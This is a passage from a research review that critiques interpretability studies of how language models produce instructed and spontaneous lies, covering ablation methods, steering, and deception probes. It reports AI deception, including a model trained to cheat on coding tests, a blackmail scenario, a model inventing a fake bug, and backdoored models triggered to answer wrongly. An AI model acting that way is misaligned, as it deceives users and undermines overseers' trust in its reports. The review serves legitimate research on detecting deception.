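The result for "Australia" is more informative about candidate answers. If the template tokens only passed on the order to lie, they would need little information about the question's subject. If they helped choose the false answer, blocking "Australia" might lead to a lie that doesn't fit the question, such as the name of a sport. That would lower the liar score, but so would a true answer, and Huan and colleagues don't report which happened.

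Windows centred on layers 10 and 12 share three layers, so the experiment can't establish that the template tokens read the subject before the order to lie. Wide windows can also make effects look larger. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that patching in Llama 3.2 1B became more effective as the window grew from one layer to three and then five, although the peak stayed at layer 10.

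#### What the last position reads

Huan and colleagues interpret the dip around layer 13 as the point where position 17 reads from the template tokens. But they zeroed the whole attention output at position 17, which also stopped it from reading the question, the instruction to lie and the rest of the prompt. To isolate the effect of the template tokens, they would have had to block only the attention from position 17 to positions 13–16.

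This kind of read may not be specific to lying either. Huan and colleagues note on their project page that the lowest score in this test, at layer 0, is not specific to lying. They don't say this about layer 13, but Llama also moves information to the last position in the middle layers in other tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, patched states while a Llama model added a number of days to a day of the week. The number reached the last position at layer 15, and the starting day seems to have reached it at about layer 18.

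### Truthful answers and a second model

Disabling the MLPs at the template tokens made little difference when the model was telling the truth. The score dropped at layer 2, but Huan and colleagues found that the model had only phrased the true answer differently and the automatic scoring had marked it wrong. Still, the ablation with the largest effect on lying also changed the wording of truthful responses, which suggests that disabling the earliest MLPs has some general effect on the output.

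They also zeroed all attention output at the template tokens during truthful runs, five layers at a time, and again saw little change. This is a stricter test than blocking access to "Australia", because the template tokens could receive no information from the prompt in those layers. The model could still name the right capital, presumably because position 17 can get the answer directly from the question.

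A small effect from disabling a component doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it, because other parts can compensate. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers, such as the cities in a country. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to itself, MLPs in the final layers raised the answers' scores more than they had before. Similar compensation could hide a contribution by the template tokens to truthful answers. With five layers disabled, the template tokens can also still read the prompt in the other 27.

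The controls in Huan and colleagues' paper support the claim that disabling the template tokens damages lies more than true answers. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the tokens are used specifically for lying. The difference could have as much to do with being instructed to lie as with the false answer itself.

When repeated on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the four lying experiments showed similar dips, but in later layers. The paper's text gives the important layers as 13 to 23 of the model's 28 (46% to 82% of its depth), while the chart's caption gives them as 10 to 20 (36% to 71%). In Llama, layers 10 to 15 are at 31% to 47% of the depth.

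The Qwen results therefore support a general dependence on the template tokens in the middle of the network, but not a precise schedule. The caption also describes the last experiment as blocking attention from position 17 to the template tokens, which would be a better test than the one on Llama. But Huan and colleagues present it as a replication of the Llama experiment, so only the wording may differ. They don't report a truthful control for Qwen.

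### Zeros and unfamiliar states

Zeroing a module can change behavior for reasons unrelated to the information the module carries. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Later layers have learned to work with the component's normal outputs, which may never be close to zero.

Suppose an MLP at position 15 outputs (10, 1) when the prompt tells the model to lie and (10, −1) when it doesn't. Only the second number depends on the instruction to lie. The first is the same in both cases, and later layers may rely on it to detect the start of the assistant's turn.

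| Method | Replacement for (10, 1) | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | Both numbers |
| Mean ablation, which uses the average over many prompts | (10, 0) | The signal about lying |
| Resample ablation, which uses the output from another prompt | (10, −1) | The signal about lying, replaced by its opposite |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends the last two methods for this reason. They delete information that varies across prompts and keep what is constant. This matters a great deal for the template tokens, because they are the same in every conversation and much of what the modules output at their positions may also be constant.

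Other replacements can also produce unusual states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often move a model's states outside their normal range. Even replacing states with an average can cause problems. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied image generators whose text prompts end in template tokens. Taking the states at those tokens from another prompt barely changed the picture, but replacing them with an average over prompts sometimes changed which object appeared or how many there were.

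#### The expected answer by another route

An unusual state can also lead a model to the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026) studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention that pushed a state outside its normal range could activate them. Some interventions then produced the expected answer only because of a hidden pathway.

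Measuring how far the changed state was from normal states did not identify the interventions that worked through a hidden pathway. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance in all four models. The hidden-pathway interventions, if anything, left the state closer to normal than the others did.

How often this happens in ordinary models is uncertain. Without the added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention at the final token, on a task about singular and plural verbs. That intervention was a stress test in which the researchers searched for a direction that changed the answer, excluding the direction the model was known to use. Their check also tends to miss unusual combinations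 of individually normal values. They tested forms of patching, not zero ablation, so the low rates in the smaller models provide little evidence about the method Huan and colleagues used.

In the truthful control, the model could still name the right capital, so it had not broken down completely. But following an instruction to lie may be more fragile than answering a question, so unfamiliar states could disrupt lying first.

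#### Removing the tokens entirely

Yeo and colleagues faced a similar problem in their study of refusal, where removing the template tokens at the end of harmful requests made Gemma and Llama refuse much less often. After looking more closely, they attributed the change to the unfamiliar format rather than to the loss of a refusal signal carried by the tokens.

But the refusal features also became much less active without the tokens, so both explanations may be partly right. Neither the drop in refusals alone nor a drop in the liar score can distinguish between them.

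### Replacing the prompt with filler

While a model writes, it keeps a KV cache, which holds the information that attention needs from each earlier token at each layer. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt's part of this cache partway through a response and let the model continue. The results seem at first to show that the response hardly depends on the prompt's internal states.

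The replacement entries for the template tokens came from a prompt with the same length and chat template, but with the letter "a" repeated in place of the user's message. They therefore contained nothing about the user's question. For comparison, the researchers also set the same entries to zero.

They varied how many layers they replaced and how many tokens the model wrote first. Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, normally solved 90% of a set of 100 school mathematics problems:

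- When they replaced layers 30 and up at the start of the response, the model still solved 88% with filler but only 48% with zeros.
- When they replaced layers 27 and up at the start, it solved just 1% with zeros.
- When they waited until the model had written 25 tokens before replacing layers 27 and up, it solved 87% with filler. With zeros, it took about 170 tokens to reach that level.
- When they replaced only layers 33 and up, both methods matched the normal score.

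Replacing nearly all the layers at the start ruined the results with either method. The other models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, showed the same general pattern on math and programming problems.

These results don't conflict with those of Huan and colleagues. The filler could replace the prompt immediately only in the top few layers, while the ablations affected the model's lying mainly when applied to the lower half of the network. The later replacements worked after the model had written part of its solution, which it could then use in place of the prompt. According to the published procedure, the model also chooses its first token before any replacement. For the Australia prompt, that token begins the answer, so a replacement would come too late to affect the choice of city.

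When the same cache entries were replaced at the same time, the model's performance fell by 42 percentage points with zeros and by 2 with filler. This gap suggests that zero ablation can overstate how much a model depends on the information removed. The comparison isn't exact for ablations that zero an MLP's output, which is a different operation from zeroing a cache entry. A zeroed cache entry supplies no information but still takes a share of the attention, because its score of zero becomes $e^0 = 1$ before the weights are normalised.

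Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the upper layers need the prompt's form but not its content. Their experiment doesn't separate the template tokens from other aspects of form, such as the prompt's length, so it can't show that the model needs those tokens in particular.

They also tried replacement entries from other programming problems. In the lower layers, these did more harm than filler did, especially when the two problems called for different kinds of algorithms. Similarly, if patching the template tokens changes the response, the cause may be the information the researchers inserted rather than the loss of the original information.

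### Swapping one answer for another

A more specific test replaces one answer in a state with another and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one case, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" at the colon before the answer, and the model said "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the J-lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

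The swap first measures how much of each direction the state $h$ contains. With the two directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the amounts are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If a state contains 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby", it contains 0.5 and 3 afterward, and everything outside those two directions stays the same. An ablated MLP loses all of its output, whatever that contains, but this swap changes only the candidate answer.

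Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap in all 14 categories, using replacement items that had not been among the model's ten most likely outputs. They counted how often the new item reached the top five:

| What they swapped | New item in the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two items | 88% |
| The part of each item's representation that J-lens directions can express | 59% |
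| The rest of each item's representation | 5% |

For the second and third rows, they took the model's state just before it responded to "Tell me about" each item and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector in two. The first part, called the J-space component, was the best approximation they could build from 16 J-lens directions. It accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance but influenced the answer far more than the remainder did. The remainder's small effect (5%) disappeared when they kept the relevant J-lens directions at their original values throughout the network, so it had also passed through those directions.

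These percentages are the share of items that reached the top five, not the share of responses that changed. The result is still strong evidence that a candidate answer visible in the J-lens can determine the response. But the researchers made the swap at every position in the prompt, so the result doesn't show where the model reads the answer from. They read "Soccer" at the colon, but the change to "Rugby" may have depended partly on earlier tokens.

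The position can matter a great deal, as it did when Zahedi and colleagues swapped "Texas" for "California". Huan and colleagues did not try such a swap at the template tokens.

One way to do so would be to find two wordings of the instruction to lie that lead to different false answers to the same question, such as "Melbourne" and "Sydney". A researcher could then insert the states at positions 13 to 16 from the "Sydney" run into the "Melbourne" run. Both runs would have the same subject and intention, so if the response changed to "Sydney", the template tokens would carry something specific to that answer. If it stayed "Melbourne" at every layer, the cities the lens shows there would probably have no influence on which lie the model tells.

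*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) is a good model for the controls. Its patching experiments on three small models used 128 questions to choose the layers and another 512 to test them. The researchers swapped states in both directions. They also replaced states with themselves, which should change nothing, and added random changes of the same size as the real ones. In the lying experiment, if a random change turned "Melbourne" into "Sydney" as often as the real one did, that would show that the template tokens were sensitive to disturbance, not that they carried the answer.

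## How honest and deceptive answers differ

Huan and colleagues conclude that "the dummy tokens are specifically used for lying" because disabling parts of the network at these template tokens damaged lies far more than true answers. But the lying prompts also required an extra step. To answer a plain question about Australia's capital, the model only had to recall a fact, while an order to lie required it to recall the fact and then change the answer to fit the instruction.

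### Instructions that change the answer

This extra step could explain the result even if deception has no special role. The logit lens showed "Canberra" at the question mark, so a model answering truthfully may have little left to compute at the template tokens, while a model instructed to lie still has to replace "Canberra" with another city. Only six positions come after both the instruction to lie and the word "Australia", and five of them are template tokens. If a model combines instructions with facts at whatever positions follow both, it would use the template tokens for any instruction that changes the answer, including harmless ones.

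A few extra prompts would separate the two explanations:

| Instruction added to the Australia question | Likely answer | Changes the answer | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Canberra | No | No |
| Tell the truth | Canberra | No | No |
| Tell a lie | Melbourne | Yes | Yes |
| Name a neighbouring country's capital instead | Wellington | Yes | No |
| Name a large Australian city that isn't the capital | Melbourne | Yes | No |

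The last prompt is the most useful because an honest model and a lying one would write the same word. If disabling the MLPs at positions 13 to 16 changed "Melbourne" back to "Canberra" in both cases, the template tokens would matter for following the instruction, whether or not it called for a lie. If only the lie changed back, the scratchpad claim would be much stronger. Researchers would have to score whether each answer followed its instruction, since the liar score doesn't apply to honest answers.

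As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have included this control. In the closest work, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside each attention module, by how much their output at the last prompt token differed between two kinds of prompt. One ranking compared prompts in which a user stated a correct belief with prompts in which a user stated an incorrect one. The other compared prompts containing a true statement with prompts containing a false one. In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads.

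When Pandey replaced the true and false statements with a different task that still involved judging correctness, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads. It fell to 5 in a task without that judgement, which counts against the idea that these heads respond to any task. But when the model was told to state a falsehood, the overlap with the first comparison was only 6, barely more than in the task without that judgement. In six other models, this overlap ranged from 25% to 74%.

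Pandey also traced the connections between heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the connections' effects correlated at 0.97 or higher across the three tasks, which suggests that instructed lying uses much of the same machinery, but that figure covers only the 216 connections common to all three tasks. Every measurement comes from the last prompt token, so the study can't show whether a harmless change of answer depends on positions 13 to 16.

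### Twelve heads and a lying direction

Huan and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that lying depends on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 heads in each layer, or 1,024 in total. When they zeroed single heads in layers 13 and 15, most had little effect on lying, but a few had a large one. They then built up a set of heads, each time adding the one that reduced lying the most when zeroed along with those already chosen.

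Zeroing 12 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary error. The effect carried over to longer answers. When asked for an untruthful answer about Jeff Bezos, the intact model called him a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads zeroed it described him as the founder of Amazon.

The model therefore needs very few heads to follow an instruction to lie. These heads may deal with deception, or they may let an instruction override the usual answer. Huan and colleagues don't report whether the model could still name a neighbouring country's capital without them.

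They found a "lying direction" in a different way, from 200 pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt in a pair asked the model to describe the capital of France factually, and the other told it to state that the capital was Berlin. They subtracted the honest state from the lying state at each layer, then used principal component analysis to find the main direction of variation in the differences. The lying signal measures how strongly a state points in that direction.

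In the example they show, the signal went through three stages:

- In layers 0 to 10, it was weak. Huan and colleagues associate these layers with basic processing and recall of the truth.
- In layers 10 to 15, it varied widely, which they interpret as the model registering the request to lie.
- In layers 15 to 31, it was steady, and they suggest that the model is refining the lie.

The middle stage matches the layers where the attention ablations had their clearest effects, but Huan and colleagues call for testing on a larger and more varied set of prompts. The France prompt supplies the false answer, so the model doesn't have to invent one. A direction built from such pairs may partly represent an instruction to repeat a stated falsehood.

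#### Steering toward honesty

To steer the model, Huan and colleagues added the direction to its states in layers 10 to 15:

$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \lambda v^{(l)}$$

Here $v^{(l)}$ points toward honesty and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda = 1$, the share of honest answers rose from 20% to 60%, even though the model was still prompted to lie. With $\lambda = -1$, it fell to zero. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped only slightly at $\lambda = 1$, from 61.3% to 59.7%.

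The rise in honest answers is better evidence than the fall, because a model that produces nonsense also stops giving honest answers. Even the rise needs a comparison with random directions, which Huan and colleagues don't report. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, ran such a comparison on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using false answers that the model had given without being told to lie. Steering against deception made 86% to 97% of them honest, depending on the source of the direction, while random directions of the same strength made 35% honest on average. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, steering made half of the dishonest answers honest, so disturbing the model at random could account for a substantial part of the effect.

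The effect of steering in a sales experiment is harder to explain as the removal of an explicit order to lie. Huan and colleagues told a sales agent that a bicycle helmet caused severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. When a customer with sensitive skin asked about the risk, the unsteered agent replied that only "a tiny fraction" had experienced any issues, while the steered agent disclosed the danger in its first answer. The direction evidently affects more than the model's response to the word "lie".

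### Whether the truth survives the instruction

A model told to lie might work out the truth and reverse it late in the network, or its middle layers might already contain the false answer. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, argue for a late reversal. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and had them answer "True" or "False" under three prompts:

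- The truthful prompt called the model an honest assistant and told it to assess the statement correctly.
- The neutral prompt asked for an assessment without mentioning honesty.
- The deceptive prompt called the model a dishonest assistant and told it to assess the statement incorrectly.

Linear probes trained to predict the answer from the state at the last token before the response were most accurate near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, under all three prompts. The answer was already readable about halfway up the layers, which is informative because it only has to be readable at this token by the top layer.

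Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the three prompts, so there was no single boundary that predicted the answer under all of them. Their argument assumes there was one, in the middle layers. From this they conclude that the model must keep the fact and that later layers must raise the score of the opposite word.

Suppose that one number in the state is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one when the model is honest. Under an order to lie, the number could stay the same until later layers reverse the answer, or it could already have changed sign. For a true statement, the two cases look like this:

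| Under an order to lie | Number in the middle layers | Probe trained on lying prompts | Probe trained on honest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers reverse the answer | +1 | Predicts "False" | Predicts "True" |
| The reversal has already happened | −1 | Predicts "False" | Predicts "False" |

A probe trained on lying prompts is perfectly accurate in both cases, because training gives it a negative weight in one and a positive weight in the other. Only a probe trained on honest prompts and applied to lying prompts without retraining distinguishes the two cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends testing one fixed direction in every condition before concluding that a representation has changed.

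That paper's results lend some support to a late reversal. It used a game in which a model answered allies truthfully but, under a deceptive instruction, answered rivals falsely. Probes trained on the exchanges with allies detected the true answer at middle layers and the reversed answer only at later layers. Long and colleagues infer the same pattern, though their own probes could not have established it.

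Even a fixed probe needs careful prompts. When a model is honest, the correct judgement and the word it is about to write are both "True", so a probe could learn either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore also recommends separating the answer's meaning from the symbol that expresses it, for example by having the model answer with a letter whose meaning changes between questions.

#### Shifts in features

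Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active under each prompt. In Llama, the average features under the truthful and deceptive prompts diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15, and the difference peaked at layer 16. The truthful and neutral prompts stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (identical directions score 1).

These shifts don't show that the model reversed its judgement of each statement, because Long and colleagues averaged the features over a whole dataset. If half the statements are true and the model reverses every judgement, the true and false statements swap features and the average stays the same. A change in the average must come from something else, such as the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the prompt or the model's preparation to follow that instruction. The shift also happens in the middle of the network,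 so it doesn't show where a late reversal would happen. Long and colleagues changed no internal states, so their results don't show whether any of these features affect the answer.

#### Models that did not lie

Long and colleagues write that all the models they tested readily followed the deceptive prompt. Their own figures for simple affirmative statements show otherwise:

| Model | Correct under the neutral prompt | Correct under the deceptive prompt |
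|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% |

Mistral almost never followed the instruction to lie. Gemma-2-2B scored close to 50% on most types of statement, which is what a model would get on a balanced test by always writing the same word. The internal analysis used Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the two models that followed the instruction most often. Both followed it less often when a statement contained "not": Llama judged 32% of those statements correctly, and Gemma-2-9B 44%.

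Whether a model obeys the instruction to lie matters because the paper sometimes describes the probes' target as the answer the model gave and sometimes as the answer it was told to give. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the true one. A probe trained to predict the instructed answer could therefore succeed by detecting the true answer and reversing it, even in a model like Mistral that went on to answer truthfully. High accuracy would then show that the model's state contained information about the truth, but not that the model had lied.

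### Searching for the truth in GPT-2

If a lying model computes the truth and suppresses it late, a logit lens should sometimes reveal the truth in the middle layers, as it did with "Canberra". Nyoma (2026) tested this in *Rift* by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model without chat training, to answer simple questions correctly, except when a trigger word in the prompt called for a wrong answer. The lens recovered the true answer in only 5% to 15% of cases.

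This result is weak evidence about what happens in chat models. Nyoma points out that GPT-2's middle layers don't decode cleanly through the unembedding, so the truth may have been present in a form the lens couldn't decode. The lies also came from fine-tuning on 25 facts, not from an instruction the model had to interpret, and there were no template tokens between the question and the answer. The low recovery rate still suggests that the Australia readings may not generalise to other models and other ways of producing lies.

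The one difference the lens showed between lies and honest answers was that the top prediction in GPT-2's upper layers changed more often during lies. The number of changes separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92, and from a second model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.97. Nyoma had trained that model to answer every question wrongly, so it never had to switch between true and false answers.

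#### Residual rank

Nyoma's main measure, residual rank, is meant to capture the conflict between what a model knows and what it writes. The states of all $L$ tokens at one layer form a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. Residual rank is the share left over after the eight largest:

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

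In GPT-2 small, the measure averaged 0.165 for lies, 0.076 for honest answers and 0.077 for the second model's wrong answers. Both models produced the same wrong answers, so Nyoma concludes that the measure tracks conflict with known facts.

But the trigger word appeared only in the lying prompts, and the two conditions without it scored almost the same. An extra token alone can raise residual rank. If all the singular values were equal, a 10-token prompt would score 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 and a 12-token prompt would score 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. Nyoma could have ruled out the trigger word as the cause by training a model to respond to it with a correct answer.

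The evidence from instruct models is better. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini played a bluffing game in which they had to invent a lie and make the user believe it. Each lie had a higher residual rank than a truthful answer about the same fact, given while helping a teammate (24 of 24 pairs in Qwen and 11 of 11 in Phi). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap between lies and honest answers shrank from 49% to 33% but didn't disappear when Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying prompts. The padding was a repeated word, which may add less variety than the sentences in a lying prompt.

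These tests still lack a control in which a harmless instruction changes the answer. Asking for a neighbouring country's capital, for example, might also raise residual rank, since the model would have to keep track of both countries. The measure also covers the whole prompt, so it can't show whether the conflict occurs at the template tokens.

Nyoma's steering was much less successful than Huan and colleagues'. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the average difference between lying and honest states never produced a plausible lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the truth. Adding it always stopped the model from giving the right answer, but the model gave words like "Harmony" in place of "Mercury". Steering had appeared completely successful on a looser test that counted any incorrect answer as a lie.

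### When the prompt does not ask for a lie

Luikham compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with spontaneous deception, which the prompt doesn't ask for. The prompts described a situation and a relevant fact. Some told the model to be honest or deceptive, and others only gave it a reason to mislead by inventing something or leaving something out.

The table gives probe scores at layer 35 as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive cases, where 0.5 is chance:

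| Kind of deception | States the probe read | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Response tokens | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Response tokens | 0.93 |
| Spontaneous | Last prompt token | 0.53 |

The perfect score is weak evidence that the probe detects deception, because a probe can reach it by detecting the instruction. In the spontaneous cases, another model labelled each response by its content, and similar prompts led to both honest and deceptive answers. Just before those responses began, the probe could barely predict which kind would follow.

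This fits the idea that spontaneous deception is often determined while Llama writes its answer, but doesn't prove it, since a linear probe could miss a more complex signal. If the software samples tokens at random, the outcome may also depend on chance, in which case no probe could predict it perfectly from the prompt.

The best steering directions came from the last prompt token, even though their natural variation there hardly predicts deception. On a scale from 0 to 100, a direction taken from instructed lies raised the average score for invented claims in the spontaneous cases from 6 to 85, and one taken from spontaneous lies raised it to 46. But Luikham added the directions at every token during the response, so their success doesn't show that the choice between honesty and deception occurs at the last prompt token.

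#### Which tokens a probe averages

The choice of tokens affects both a probe's score and what it can learn. Researchers often average the states over a whole response, which weakens any signal that appears at only one word. Suppose a number in the state is 2 at the word that contains the lie and 0 at the other tokens. In a 20-token response, the average is 0.1. Averaging only the last four tokens gives 0.5 if the lie is among them and 0 if it isn't. A feature of the response's style with a value of 0.5 at every token keeps that value under either method, so averaging the whole response makes style easier for the probe to learn than the lie.

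Averaging a model's states over a long response can also preserve information about the prompt's instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* inserted responses that stated no answer, and so contained no lie, after honest and deceptive instructions. Probes that averaged the states over these responses still distinguished the two instructions. Such probes could therefore score high on ordinary responses by detecting the instruction.

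*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that existing probes failed to detect falsehoods that a model stated while role-playing. The probes often tracked something that correlated with truth in their training data, such as whether the model had obeyed an instruction or how likely the response was.

These results also bear on an exploratory finding in Nyoma's paper. Probes trained on instructed lies about geography worked perfectly on science and history, but they also scored at least 0.965 at every layer tested. If those layers include the earliest ones, the probes scored this high before the model could have worked out a specific false answer. Nyoma warns that the probes may have detected the role-play template that all the lies shared.

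#### "Fake" and "secretly" before the response

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the J-lens to look for a hidden tendency to deceive, in a model whose developers had deliberately let it learn to cheat on coding tasks. The training had four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Latest training | Words about deception at the start of the response |
|---|---|---|
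| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training | Almost none |
| After documents | Synthetic texts describing ways to cheat on coding tasks | Many |
| After reinforcement learning | Practice on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat | Most |
| After safety training | Training for good behaviour, which left some misbehaviour in coding | Fewer, but still present |

Gurnee and colleagues gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half included a test that the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the J-lens's top ten in the middle layers.

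The researchers read the states at the colon after "Assistant", before the model had produced anything, and at the word "I", which they forced the model to begin with. They also averaged the counts over the first 20 tokens of the model's own response. The table covers the readings at "I", where the signal was strongest. For one request for code to check credit card numbers, the baseline's readout at "I" included "code" and "request", while the other three checkpoints' readouts included words such as "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately".

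The forced "I" is already part of the response, so the strongest readings don't come from a template token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tendency to deceive may be tied to the model's identity, which "I" could bring up. The readings also concern a general tendency rather than a particular lie. The credit card request gave the model no test to cheat on, and the words don't show what false code it might write.

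The signal was already substantial after the synthetic documents, before the model had practised cheating, so it may partly reflect an association between coding and the texts about cheating. The signal was absent on non-coding prompts, which fits both that explanation and a tendency to cheat only when coding. Gurnee and colleagues don't report testing whether removing these words' directions makes the code more honest.

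The words the J-lens shows before a response can be misleading about what the model will do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a motive and the means to blackmail an executive. The J-lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before the response, but the unmodified model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

"Fake" and "fictional" had appeared earlier in the prompt, apparently because the model recognised the situation as artificial. When the researchers removed the directions for these words, along with others related to testing, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In this case, "fake" was part of a representation that suppressed misconduct.

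Sometimes the signs of deception appear only after the response has begun. In a coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model's plan changed and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. A readout at the template tokens would have been too early to catch this decision, which the model made after its search failed.

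### Confidence in a false answer

The logit lens gives the probability of the next word, not how likely the model rates its answer to be true. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate each answer from 0 to 1 on belief, or how likely it was to be correct, and on commitment, or how firmly the model could defend it.

When three models followed instructions to give a plain or credible-sounding false answer, their average belief in the deceptive responses was between 0.05 and 0.12, and their average commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. Telling the models to express as much certainty as possible raised commitment further but barely affected belief. On a set of ethical scenarios, one Qwen model's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

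The gap also appeared when the prompt didn't ask for a false answer. In Qwen and GLM, average commitment exceeded belief in every group of deceptive responses and was at or below belief in every group of honest ones. Both ratings were lower for deceptive answers than for honest ones, but belief usually fell much more.

Low belief also predicted unrequested deception fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.88 across the two models and two benchmarks. Including instructed lies raised the AUROC to as high as 0.99, though partly because the prompts differed.

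The ratings come from the end of the response, so they don't show what the model had computed at the template tokens. Asad and colleagues also showed Qwen and GLM their answers again without the original instructions, and the models still gave much lower belief ratings to the unrequested deceptive answers (0.16 to 0.56) than to the honest ones (0.77 to 0.81). The models could do this by assessing the visible answer afresh, even if they hadn't known it was false when they wrote it. In a further test, Asad and colleagues used a probe to detect deception from internal states, but found no evidence that the signal was active while the model was writing.

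Training can also remove this warning sign of deception. Asad and colleagues tested models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them answer questions incorrectly. When the trigger was a female name, versions of Gemma and Qwen rated their belief in their false answers at 0.84 and 0.87 on average, which suggests they were closer to being wrong than to lying.

### The instability of deceptive choices

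*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) found that deceptive answers were easier to overturn than honest ones. The researchers gave models moral dilemmas, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a teammate's work, and varied how much there was to lose by being honest. When they reworded the dilemma, sampled another response or added a little random noise to the models' internal states, the models switched from the deceptive option to the honest one more often than the reverse. Reasoning in writing before answering also made the models more honest.

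Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers occupy larger and more stable regions of the space of internal states. But a simple preference for honesty would produce much of the same difference in stability. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. If every dilemma had the same 80% chance of an honest answer on each attempt, a new attempt would overturn 80% of deceptive answers and only 20% of honest ones, whatever the shape of the space.

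A more balanced comparison offers some support for the geometric account. Yuan and colleagues stopped a small Gemma model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it choose between an honest and a deceptive option. They used as many cases in which reasoning changed the choice from honest to deceptive as the reverse. The model still stayed with the deceptive option for shorter stretches than with the honest one, even when its final choice was deceptive.

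These models were choosing an option in a dilemma, which is a different task from inventing a false capital, and they were not told to lie. But if instructed lies are similarly unstable, Huan and colleagues' ablations may have turned lies into true answers simply by disturbing the model.

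## Whether extra placeholder tokens give a model room to compute

If a model can use template tokens as a scratchpad, adding contentless tokens between the question and the answer should sometimes help it. Researchers call these filler tokens, or pause tokens when they train the model to use a special token. Ordinary chat models tested in 2023 did not benefit from filler tokens. Larger models tested since 2025 often do better with them on arithmetic, mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts, and in two open models part of the computation happens at the filler tokens.

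### Parallel and sequential work

Each extra token adds a column to the grid of positions and layers. The Australia prompt fills 17 × 32 = 544 cells in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ten dots would add 320 more. The model could then run attention and an MLP at ten more positions in every layer. But each layer takes its inputs from the layer before, so a chain of steps that ends in the first response token can pass through at most 32 layers, however many dots come before it.

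Suppose a small network has three layers, and each position can do one lookup or one addition per layer. One task is to add the atomic numbers of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and neon. A second task is to look up selenium's atomic number, find the US state that joined the union in that position, look up how many counties that state has, and find the element whose atomic number equals the number of counties.

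| Layer | Adding four atomic numbers | Following a chain of four facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four positions look up 6, 7, 8 and 10 | Selenium is number 34 |
| 2 | Two positions compute 6 + 7 = 13 and 8 + 10 = 18 | The 34th state is Kansas |
| 3 | The last position computes 13 + 18 = 31 | Kansas has 105 counties |
| Result | Finished | One step short of dubnium, element 105 |

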